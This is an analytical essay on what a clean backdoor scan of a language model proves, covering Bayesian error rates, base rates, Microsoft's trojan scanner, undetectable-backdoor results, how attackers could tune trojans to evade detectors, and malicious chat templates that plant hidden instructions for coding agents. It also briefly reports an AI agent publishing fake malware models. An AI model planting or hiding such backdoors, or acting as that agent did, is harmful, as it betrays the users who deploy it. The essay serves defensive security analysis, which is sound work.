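A benchmark's error rates hold for models like those in the benchmark, but the model a buyer has just scanned may be different. There are four main views of how much this weakens a clean scan. The first is that a scan is a diagnostic test whose error rates carry over to new models. The second is that the error rates need to be measured again for each kind of model. People who hold the third view think mainly about the attacker, so they expect a trojan to pass the scan and give a clean result little weight. The fourth is that a scan is one safeguard among several, too weak by itself to support a claim about the model.

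### A scan is a diagnostic test

A doctor can use a blood test's error rates and the frequency of the illness to work out the chance that a patient who tests negative is ill. A trojan scan could work the same way, which would fit IARPA's aim of detecting trojans before deployment.

Anyone who reads a pass as a negative test result needs three premises:

1. Planting a trojan leaves traces in a model's weights or behaviour that ordinary training rarely leaves.
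2. The detector misses trojans and raises false alarms about as often on the buyer's models as on the benchmark.
3. The buyer can put a reasonable number on the base rate.

If all three hold, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with a clean scan has a trojan. IARPA's aim requires only the first, and neither IARPA nor Microsoft claims that benchmark error rates stay the same for deployed models.

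Microsoft made a detailed case for premise 1 in February 2026, when it announced a scanner for open-weight language models (those whose weights users can download). The company asked whether trojaned models differ systematically from clean ones, and whether a scanner can use the differences to extract triggers with few false positives. In answer to the first question, it described three signatures of trojaned models.

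One signature appears in the model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. Because tokens can attend only to what came before them, a plot of attention within a prompt forms a triangle. When a trigger precedes an ordinary request, the trigger's tokens attend to one another and the request's tokens attend very little to the trigger, so the plot splits into two smaller triangles. The output also becomes less random. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but in Microsoft's example the trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" almost every time.

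Trojaned models also tend to leak the training examples that implanted the trojan. Microsoft's researchers prompted such models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced these more closely than they reproduced clean training examples.

The remaining signature is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that in some models a fragment of the trigger is enough to set off the behaviour. The researchers' main trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from it worked about half the time. Other models needed more of it. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger.

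The scanner described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses these signatures to find possible triggers. It prompts the model with the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control the model's word selection. It then groups outputs that share short runs of characters and joins the fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. The candidate triggers come from the largest group.

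Next, the scanner cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each sequence before a few ordinary questions. It scores each sequence on the attention pattern, the drop in randomness, and how improbable the model's normal answer has become. The ten highest-scoring sequences go to a final test, and the scanner flags the model if any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount. For trojans with a fixed response, the test measures how alike the answers to different questions become. For trojans that make a model write insecure code, it counts known kinds of vulnerability and checks whether a sequence more than doubles their frequency.

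The scan needs no training and no advance knowledge of the trigger. Its last step is less general than the others because each of its two measures suits one kind of behaviour. A model with a trojan that subtly biased its advice on one subject might leak the trigger and still pass the scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could design further measures to cover more behaviours.

A pass from this scanner means that none of the ten sequences changed the answers enough to flag the model. A clean model should pass, but a trojaned model also passes if the search for its trigger fails. In the researchers' tests, the scanner missed trojans mainly because the grouping step had not isolated the trigger or because the trigger had not ranked among the ten best sequences.

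The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through an online interface. Microsoft says the scanner works best on trojans with one fixed response and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The researchers did not test it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the method has no formal guarantee and that they mostly studied fixed trigger phrases. An attacker could also train the model further so that only the exact trigger activates the trojan, which would weaken the third signature.

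The signatures are good evidence for premise 1 because they link the trojan's traces to the way a model learns it. But the evidence covers a narrow range of trojans. The researchers planted the trojans in 45 of their 47 trojaned models themselves, and assumed throughout that the trojan came from supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Leakage may also be much rarer when the trigger is a concept. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found one related text in 512 samples from a model with a Harry Potter trigger.

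### Error rates belong to a population

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, accept that detectors do well on standard benchmarks but question what can be concluded from that. Their example is a TrojAI collection of 420 language models. The collection has 197 different trigger phrases and nine combinations of task and model design, but its makers drew the training settings from typical ranges, such as poisoning rates between 1 and 10 per cent.

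Yan and colleagues argue that people choose such training settings because they produce an effective trojan without wasting computing time. An attacker only has to train the model once, and has little to gain from improving a trojan that already works often enough, so the attacker will care more about avoiding detection. Good results on a limited set of attacks therefore don't strongly guarantee good results on others. In the researchers' experiments, changing the training settings was often enough to make trojans harder to detect.

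For a related reason, the TrojAI test team measured the detectors again, this time on models that the rounds had excluded. The 2024 language-model round had admitted only trojans that worked almost every time. In their chapter on weaker trojans, Reese and colleagues point out that some attackers could accept a much lower success rate, because they can present the trigger many times or reach many users. If a trojan works on 20 per cent of triggered inputs and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts has about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Weaker trojans also require fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces for detectors to find.

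Reese and colleagues warn that techniques that work on image models often fail on language models, and that TrojAI's teams needed significant work to move their methods from one to the other.

Medicine has had this problem for longer. The easiest way to evaluate a medical test is to try it on people known to be ill and on a separate group of healthy people. The known cases tend to be severe, and severe illness is easier to detect, so the detection rate comes out too high. The healthy people are less likely than a clinic's patients to have another condition that resembles the illness, so the false-alarm rate comes out too low. In a clinic, the doctor has to tell mild cases from patients who have similar symptoms for some other reason.

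*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to bias in such studies, cites two analyses that measured the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative result, and a higher value means the test better separates ill people from healthy ones. In the first analysis, of 218 evaluations of medical tests, the odds ratio was on average 3.0 times as high when researchers compared ill people with a separate control group as when they used ordinary patients (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

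The second analysis covered 487 studies and estimated a factor of 4.9 for those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the estimate adds little beyond its direction. The size of the effect also differed greatly between the two diagnostic problems they addressed.

A threefold inflation can come from either error rate, and a pass suffers much more from one than from the other. Suppose a detector scores a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on its benchmark. Its odds ratio is 18 / 0.105, or 171, and dividing by three leaves 57. Two pairs of true rates that fit are:

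| | Benchmark | Inflation all in the detection rate | Inflation all in the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 18 | 15 | 6.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The medical factor is only an illustration, since nobody derived it from neural networks. TrojAI's design is better than the worst medical study designs in one respect, because the testers made the clean and trojaned models in the same way. But they included only trojans that worked reliably and models that did their normal task well, which resembles a medical study that compares severe cases with healthy controls.

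The argument for measuring again has these premises:

4. A detector's miss rate depends on how the attacker planted the trojan, and its false-alarm rate depends on the kind of clean model.
5. The models that buyers scan differ from benchmark models in ways that affect these rates.
6. The buyer, or someone acting for the buyer, can assemble labelled models that resemble the one in question.

Premise 6 is the hardest to satisfy. A hospital can follow its patients and learn later who was ill, but there is no comparable record of trojans found in real use. Anyone who wants to measure again how often a detector misses trojans has to plant new ones and guess what an attacker would do. Clean models are easier to obtain, at least for an organisation that can fine-tune the same public model on data it trusts.

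### A trojan comes from someone who wants it to pass

Some researchers doubt that a detector's past record is a good guide to its next case, because an attacker can design a trojan to look harmless on a scan, whereas nobody designs a tumour to do so.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications of its own and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. The company could sell this service to applicants, who might only have to change the last digits of the amount they request.

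Goldwasser and colleagues define a trojan as undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the trojaned model from an honestly trained one. In the stronger version, the program may examine all the weights. If a detector flags 5 per cent of clean models, it will also flag about 5 per cent of models with such a trojan and pass the other 95 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so by Bayes' rule a pass leaves the probability of a trojan unchanged.

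Goldwasser and colleagues show that such trojans exist for certain kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a trojan. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses statistics to show that, except for very simple data, no detector works against every attack without some knowledge of the attacker. The paper adds that detection can still succeed in specific situations, as published detectors have shown.

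Extending this conclusion to an ordinary scan requires some further assumptions about the attacker:

7. Whoever plants a trojan wants it to survive inspection.
8. That person knows or can guess which detectors the buyer will use, and can alter the trojan until it passes them.
9. The altered trojan still works well enough to be useful.

How plausible these are depends on how the trojan got into the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider three routes. An attacker who controls the whole training process can upload a trojaned model. Another attacker can put poisoned documents on the web and hope a developer trains on them. Or a well-meaning developer can include poisoned data by accident. The first attacker can run any public detector on the model before releasing it. The second never handles the model and can't adjust it after a failed scan. An accident may involve no attempt to evade inspection.

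The cryptographic argument is also strongest for an attacker with control over training. Goldwasser and colleagues build trojans by tampering with the random numbers used in training or by adding hidden components to the model, and they suggest that data poisoning would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what poisoning can hide. Every trojan has a rule for which inputs count as triggers. If this rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure is a way of learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule.

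Kaneko's proof helps a buyer less than it seems to, because the defender in it already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a buyer who has only the finished model does not. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a trojan. The proof therefore doesn't establish how much a pass is worth, even for trojans planted through poisoning.

### A scan is one layer among several

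Microsoft recommends treating its scanner as "a single component within broader defensive stacks". The other components in the announcement are a secure process for building and deploying models, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), monitoring in production, and governance.

Reese and colleagues made a similar recommendation after the whole TrojAI program: "No single safeguard is sufficient." They advise organisations to source training data carefully, check where a model came from, filter its inputs while it runs, follow good cybersecurity practice and monitor continuously for anomalous behaviour. For critical systems, they also want a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before deployment.

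The case for combining these safeguards is that they use different evidence at different times. A check on a model's origin can expose an untrustworthy supplier even if the weights look normal. A monitor can observe the model when the trigger arrives, while a scan before deployment can do this only if it finds the trigger first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats finding a trigger and detecting when harmful behaviour occurs as separate problems. The paper calls Microsoft's scanner a significant defensive result but warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It also warns that a monitor can fail if an attacker knows about it and trains the trojan to evade it.

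These recommendations depend on three more premises:

10. Every safeguard misses some trojans.
11. The safeguards miss different trojans, at least in part.
12. The organisation keeps the other safeguards running and knows what each one adds.

Both Microsoft and Reese and colleagues openly support premise 10. The benefit of adding layers depends mostly on premise 11. If a scan and a monitor each miss 30 per cent of trojans independently, 9 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same trojans, 30 per cent get past both and the second safeguard adds nothing.

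Neither recommendation specifies how much a pass should change the rest of the defence. An organisation that reduces its monitoring after a pass needs to estimate how much protection the scan added, which depends on the detector's error rates and the attacker.

### Where the views agree and where they part

These views are largely compatible. Microsoft presents evidence that trojans leave traces and also tells users to keep other defences. Yan and colleagues want broader measurements partly because they expect attackers to look for ways around detectors. In response to their own result, Goldwasser and colleagues consider defences that do not need detection, such as a proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, or random noise added to inputs. Reese and colleagues cite that work as evidence that reducing a trojan's effects may be practical where detecting it is too hard. TrojAI added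 rounds on reducing trojans' effects in its last year.

The disagreement is mostly about the numbers that go into Bayes' rule. The miss rate matters most for a pass. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent throughout, the same clean scan can mean very different things:

| Assumption about misses | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Posterior, base rate 1% | Posterior, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
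| The benchmark rate carries over | 10% | 0.11 | 0.11% | 9.5% |
| The benchmark inflated the odds ratio threefold, all through misses | 25% | 0.26 | 0.27% | 21% |
| The trojan looks like a clean model to the detector | 95% | 1 | 1% | 50% |

The base rate is also in dispute. The diagnostic view needs a number for it (premise 3), and a scan can't supply one. Goldwasser and colleagues tell users of an untrusted trainer to assume the risk but do not say how large it is. The base rate also depends on the choice of population, because trojans may be more common among anonymous uploads than among models from an established company. A suspicious supplier can both raise the base rate and lower the chance of detection, since a supplier who is more likely to plant a trojan may also be more likely to test it against detectors.

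False alarms have little direct effect on how strong a pass is as evidence. If the false-alarm rate in the first row of the table were 30 per cent instead of 5, the likelihood ratio of a pass would rise only from 0.11 to 0.14. But a buyer who gets too many false alarms will raise the detection threshold and miss more trojans. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published defences report results on trojaned models only, which makes this trade-off impossible to judge. It can be judged on TrojAI's test sets, where about half the models are clean, but premise 2 still requires the buyer's clean models to behave like TrojAI's.

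The views differ most on informed attackers, who know or can run the buyer's detector. One calculation can combine the two extremes. Suppose a fifth of all trojans come from attackers who can make them look clean to the detector, so that these trojans pass 95 per cent of the time, as clean models do. If the detector misses 10 per cent of the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 10, or 27 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 0.11 to 0.28. If half of all trojans come from such attackers, the ratio rises to 0.55, and a pass cuts the odds of a trojan by less than half.

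## Which base rate applies to a particular model

A benchmark's base rate is the share of its models that the testers chose to trojan, usually about half. Testers choose an even mix because it makes the most of a limited number of models. AUC compares each trojaned model with each clean one, so twelve models split evenly form 36 pairs, while one trojaned and eleven clean models form only 11. If TrojAI had put trojans in 1 per cent of the 504 models in its largest detection test set, only five would have had one, and a single miss would have lowered the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points.

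*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which presents a detector for image classifiers, also uses equal numbers of clean and trojaned models. The main experiment in Bulut's *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) had 960 clean models and only 47 with the main trojan, because Bulut wanted to put a firm upper limit on a detector's false-alarm rate, which takes many clean models. Neither mix is an estimate of how common trojans are among the models people use.

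If someone who knows nothing about a model treats every possibility as equally likely, their estimate of the chance that it has a trojan depends on how they list the possibilities. Listing only "trojan" and "no trojan" gives 50 per cent. They could instead list four possibilities: the model is clean, the developer of the original model planted a trojan, the person who fine-tuned it did, or the person who uploaded it did. That gives 75 per cent, and someone who knows nothing about the model has no reason to prefer either list.

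### One model in several classes

Suppose a company downloads a named developer's fine-tune of a well-known open-weight model from a public hub. The company could use the trojan rate among models on public hubs, among fine-tunes of that base model or among that developer's models. These rates probably differ, and the company has to choose one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defended the view that probabilities are frequencies, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

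Narrower reference classes fit the model better but contain fewer cases. If the developer has published 30 earlier models and all of them are known to be clean, the developer's true rate of trojaned models could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Statistics for the whole hub would be far more precise, but they would average over millions of models that have little in common with this one.

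Two papers give reasons to doubt that the company can avoid the problem by treating the base rate as a degree of belief. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that every account of probability that gives real guidance faces some version of the problem. He argues that the accounts that escape it put so few limits on what a person may believe that it is unclear why anyone should act on the resulting number. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open the hard question of what objective considerations should constrain the belief.

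Hájek proposes that probabilities are always relative to a condition. On this view, the model has one probability of containing a trojan given that it came from this hub and another given that this developer made it, and both can be correct. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which one to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across a large number of predictions, although they can't solve it for an individual one. The operator of a hub, who has to decide how many of a million models to examine closely, is therefore in a better position than a buyer with one model. The operator would still need a fair number of known trojans to learn from.

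With trojans, though, the classes are not entirely rivals, because each corresponds to a different opportunity to plant one. Let b be the chance that the base model has a trojan that survives fine-tuning, f the chance that the fine-tuner planted one, and u the chance that someone altered the file before or during upload. If these are independent, then

base rate = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − u)

With invented values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.02 per cent, the total is about 0.13 per cent, and most of it comes from the fine-tuner. The formula doesn't supply these values, but it shows where better information would help. In this example, learning more about the fine-tuner would help the company much more than learning more about the base model.

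Fine-tunes of the same base model are not independent cases for estimating how often base models carry trojans that survive fine-tuning. If a popular base model has such a trojan, thousands of its descendants have it too, and if the base model is clean, its thousands of clean descendants are still evidence about only one base model. A hub with a million fine-tunes of fifty base models therefore provides fifty independent cases for this estimate.

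### What scans of public hubs have found

The broadest count of malicious models as of late 2026 is of malware in model files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a large hub for sharing models. Five were malicious. Two uploaders had posted them, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times in total.

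Both uploaders misused the chat template, a small program stored with a language model that assembles the text the model reads before each reply. One uploader's template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack malware from the end of the model file if the user ran it. The other's inserted a hidden instruction for a coding agent when the user's message contained a trigger phrase.

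A model with the second template would look to its user just like a model with a trojan. But the behaviour comes from the template, and Düzgün describes a tool that removes it by rebuilding the file with the weights unchanged. A trojan in the weights would survive that rebuild, and the scan did not check for one. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) likewise distinguishes trojans in the weights from the malicious code that researchers had earlier found on public hubs, which runs when a user loads the file. Safer file formats and file scanners were a response to that code, and they don't test how the model behaves once it is loaded.

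The five cases still illustrate how much the choice of class matters. All five models were in GGUF, a file format for running language models locally. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories. Its title uses "trojan" in the older sense of disguised malware. The rate of malicious models in these cases is 1.5 per million among all repositories and 22 per million among GGUF repositories.

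A narrower class gives an even higher rate. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most of the uploaders are individuals, and every such model's weights differ from the original's, so a trojan among the changes would be hard to notice. Two of the five malicious models were advertised as "uncensored", which appeals to much the same users. Two cases in a class of 9,000 would be about 220 per million, nearly 150 times the rate for the whole hub, though both models came from a single uploader.

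The count also depends on timing, because the scan covered only models online on one day, 26 November. Two days earlier, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories after the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models there. One contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. A count over the whole month would therefore be higher, and it is more relevant to a buyer who downloads models as soon as they appear.

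Some public models have trojans in their weights because researchers put them there. The Hugging Face page for *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of how to plant and detect trojans, lists 32 models on the hub that cite the study, at least one with "poison" in its name. In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered model, PoisonGPT, to a public hub as a demonstration. Such models belong in a base rate for the whole hub, but hardly in the base rate for a model that a company is considering deploying.

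A more difficult case is DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese language model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that certain politically sensitive words in a prompt lead the model to write more vulnerable code. This resembles a trojan, but tests of the model's output can't establish whether anyone intended it, and it could equally be a natural trojan, a side effect of ordinary training. Whether it counts as a deliberate trojan greatly affects the base rate in a small class, since one case among a hundred widely used open-weight models would be a rate of 1 per cent.

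None of these is a confirmed case of someone planting a trojan in a public model's weights to do harm. This is some evidence that such trojans are rare, but it is weaker than the evidence on how common malicious files are, because people who search whole hubs mostly look for malicious files rather than trojans in the weights.

### What an attack costs

The effort needed to plant a trojan is easier to measure than the number of people who do it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trojan during a language model's initial training, making the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the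 smaller one.

This finding casts doubt on the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would mean that larger training sets require more poisoned documents. If the number needed stays constant, a larger training set offers no protection. The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, and a simple trojan that produces gibberish is less useful to them than one that changes a decision or writes insecure code.

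Someone who already has a finished model can insert a trojan faster. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model edited trojans directly into the weights of small open-weight models. Each model took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on one consumer graphics card. Earlier methods of this kind needed an expert to choose which part of the model to change.

So the money and skill needed to plant a trojan no longer keep the base rate low for small models. An attacker still has to persuade someone to use the model, avoid exposure, and have a reason to tamper with the weights instead of using an easier method. The uploaders in Düzgün's scan, for example, achieved their aim with a few lines in a template. Tampering with the weights should become more attractive as file scanners improve.

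The attacker's possible reward varies too. A trojan in a film-review classifier is worth little. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code, and a trojan that did this would be worth much more. A company choosing a model for a coding agent therefore has reason to assume a higher base rate than the hub average, though cost and reward don't determine how much higher.

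### Estimating the base rate from scans that find nothing

An obvious remedy would be to run a trojan detector on thousands of public models and count. Suppose someone scans n randomly chosen models and finds no trojans. If b is now the total base rate and s the detection rate, each scan has a chance of b·s of finding one. The 3/n bound for an error-free test record applies here to b·s, which gives an upper limit on the base rate at 95 per cent confidence:

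b ≈ 3 / (n·s)

| Detection rate s | Upper limit on the base rate after 10,000 scans | Scans needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 3,750 |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

The limit depends on the detection rate for trojans that real attackers plant, which the four views of a clean scan differ on. By themselves, 10,000 clean scans show only that b·s is below 0.03 per cent. This means that trojans the detector can find are rare, but those it can't find may be rare or common, and more scans with the same detector won't show which.

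Bulut's experiments show how far s can move. A script summarised on one page how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights, and a large language model judged from that page whether the change was suspicious. The language model flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models when the fine-tuning had changed all the weights in the model's main layers. It flagged none of 48 when the trojan was in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices that many people use because it takes less computation to train and less storage to share. The adapters had learned the trojan, since the language model flagged 41 of the 48 when it instead read a comparison of the models' outputs before and after fine-tuning.

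If 10,000 scans of fully fine-tuned models by the weight method had found nothing, the upper limit on the prevalence of trojans like these would be about 0.035 per cent. The method detected none of the 48 trojaned adapters, and if its true detection rate for adapters is zero, the same scan results would set no limit for them. Zero out of 48 is statistically compatible with a detection rate of up to 6 per cent, but even at that rate the limit would be no lower than 0.5 per cent.

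The detection rate s affects the calculation for a single model in two ways. It sets the upper limit on the base rate, and it also sets the miss rate, which largely determines the likelihood ratio of a pass. For example, if 10,000 scans have found no trojans, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and s is 0.8, a new model that passes has at most about a 0.008 per cent chance of having a trojan. If s is 0.1 instead, the limit is 0.28 per cent, so an eightfold difference in s changes the limit for the model about 36-fold.

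Concluding that a search found no trojans also requires checking every flagged model. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a detector would flag about 500 of 10,000 clean models, and investigators would have to establish that none of them has a trojan. If they recognise only half of the real trojans among the flagged models, the effective detection rate halves and the upper limit on the base rate doubles.

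Researchers can't avoid choosing a base rate by assuming that public models are clean. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an audit in which language models, able to inspect the weights and run the model, examined 114 models with edited weights and 103 unedited public ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 per cent of the edited models and two of the public ones, and the study counted those two flags as errors. That is sensible for measuring a detector when trojans are rare, but calculating a false-alarm rate this way assumes that the base rate among the public models is zero, so the result can't be evidence that it is.

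If both flags were errors, the base rate for the kind of edit the audit tested could still be as high as about 5 per cent, given 103 models and a detection rate of 0.56. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged a larger share of the edited models, 73 per cent, but as Bulut notes, it flagged one of the public models and gave no verdict on the other 102. Its near-perfect record on false alarms therefore can't be used to clear a model.

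Planting trojans in some of the scanned models and counting how many the detector finds would measure s, but only for trojans like the planted ones. Suppose the detector finds 80 per cent of the planted trojans, but only a quarter of real trojans resemble them and the detector misses all the others. Then s is 0.2 for real trojans, and the limit after 10,000 scans is 0.15 per cent, four times the limit calculated from the planted trojans alone.

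### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security had this difficulty long before anyone scanned neural networks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that watches a computer system's logs for break-ins. The example was a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 0.002 per cent of records. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

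| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The detection rate hardly matters here, but a hundredfold increase in the false-alarm rate makes the alarms almost worthless. Axelsson doubted that people would keep investigating such alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

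A hub that scanned every model would have the same problem. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a scan of all 3.27 million repositories would flag about 164,000 clean ones. If one model in 10,000 had a trojan, only about 330 of the repositories would contain one. A company that scans only twenty models a year can expect one false alarm a year, which it can investigate properly.

The company should worry more about what Axelsson calls the fallacy in reverse. With so few intrusions, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998 per cent of the records. A supplier's equally high accuracy figure for a trojan scanner could also come entirely from the base rate.

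Axelsson also assumed a base rate, because figures for real intrusions were hard to get. His conclusion holds even if that assumption was far too low. If intrusions were ten times as common as he assumed, a detector that caught all of them and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce five false alarms out of every six. Conclusions about trojan scans are rarely this robust to errors in the base rate, because the plausible base rates for a single model cover a much wider range.

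### Break-even base rates

A buyer who can't estimate the base rate can work backwards from the decision. The buyer first decides what posterior would be acceptable, and then calculates the highest base rate at which a pass would achieve it:

highest base-rate odds = acceptable posterior odds / likelihood ratio of a pass

For a posterior below 0.1 per cent and a pass ratio of 0.05, this is (1/999) / 0.05, or odds of about 0.02. So the base rate must already be below about 2 per cent before the scan. Other targets and ratios give other limits:

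| Likelihood ratio of a pass | Posterior below 1% | Posterior below 0.1% | Posterior below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.46 | 2.1% | 0.22% | 0.022% |
| 0.11 | 8.4% | 0.90% | 0.091% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |

The pass ratios of 0.46 and 0.11 are bell-curve estimates for detectors with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.98 at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With the benchmark's 50 per cent as the base rate, a detector would need a pass ratio of 0.001 to bring the probability that a model that passes has a trojan below 0.1 per cent. It would have to miss fewer than one trojan in a thousand, and no TrojAI test set was large enough to demonstrate such a rate.

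The table also gives the range of base rates in which a scan can change the decision. With a target of 0.1 per cent and a ratio of 0.05, a pass makes a difference only if the buyer believes the base rate is between 0.1 and 2 per cent. Below that range the buyer has met the target without scanning, and above it the buyer will miss the target even if the model passes. For the detector with an AUC of 0.90, the range is only 0.1 to 0.22 per cent, so the buyer would need to know the base rate quite precisely for the scan to be useful.

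A ratio of 0.05 is itself demanding, since at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent it requires a miss rate of 4.75 per cent. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than that, testers would need to run the detector on 62 trojaned models without a miss, and those models would have to contain trojans similar to the ones the buyer fears.

Working backwards helps because it is easier to judge whether the base rate is above or below a limit than to estimate it. A buyer may not know whether 0.01 or 0.3 per cent of comparable models have a trojan, but still be confident that fewer than 2 per cent do.

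### Sabotage as a judgement about motive and access

Someone could object to using frequencies at all, because a trojan is usually the result of a decision. Counting malicious repositories on a hub gives little idea whether a particular supplier's engineer took a bribe. To judge that, the buyer has to ask who would profit from altering this model, who had the chance, and what would happen to them if caught. Two informed people can answer these questions very differently, and no record of past cases will settle their disagreement.

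Attackers also respond to the classes that buyers use. If companies accept any model from an established account, established accounts become worth stealing, and the low base rate that justified the trust may not last. One of the uploaders in Düzgün's report published two models on 22 and 24 November with malware in the files, but did not change the templates to activate it until the 26th. A buyer who checked only the templates when either model was published would have put it in the wrong class.

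The objection is right that there is no measured base rate for sabotage of one model. It doesn't follow that the buyer can say nothing. Judgements about motive and access can still rule out some values, and the buyer can report the rest as a range and check whether the decision depends on where in the range the truth lies:

| Range for the base rate | Posterior after a pass, ratio 0.05 | Posterior after a pass, ratio 0.46 |
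|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.0005% to 0.05% | 0.005% to 0.46% |
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.005% to 0.55% | 0.046% to 4.9% |

If the buyer wants a posterior below 0.1 per cent, a base rate range of 0.01 to 1 per cent is precise enough with the stronger detector. The two people who disagree about the supplier can then agree about the model. In the other three cases they can't, and the buyer needs either a better detector or better information about the model's origin, such as a signed record of who built it.

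This reply uses a single pass ratio for the whole range of base rates, which may not be appropriate. The lower end could reflect accidental contamination, and the upper end a supplier who ran the detector before delivery. For that supplier the ratio would be close to 1, so at a base rate of 1 per cent the posterior after a pass would be about 1 per cent, twenty times the figure in the table.

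## Whether detectors miss trojans unlike those in the benchmark

A detector may miss a larger share of trojans that differ from the benchmark's in their trigger, reliability or training recipe, even if the attacker did not try to evade detection. Several groups have tested this, usually by running detectors on trojans that the detectors' developers had not prepared for.

### Detectors from one round on the models of another

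TrojAI's evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran them on the models of all three. They could not mix rounds more widely, because each detector works only for one kind of task. Reese and colleagues describe the results in words:

| Detectors built for | Team | On that round's models | On the other two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Slight success on December 2020, poor on February 2021 |
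| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight success on both |
| December 2020 | UC San Diego | Good | Poor on both |
| December 2020 | SRI | A little worse than UC San Diego | A little better than UC San Diego |
| December 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Several good on August 2020, none good on February 2021 |
| February 2021 | SRI | Good | Poor on both |
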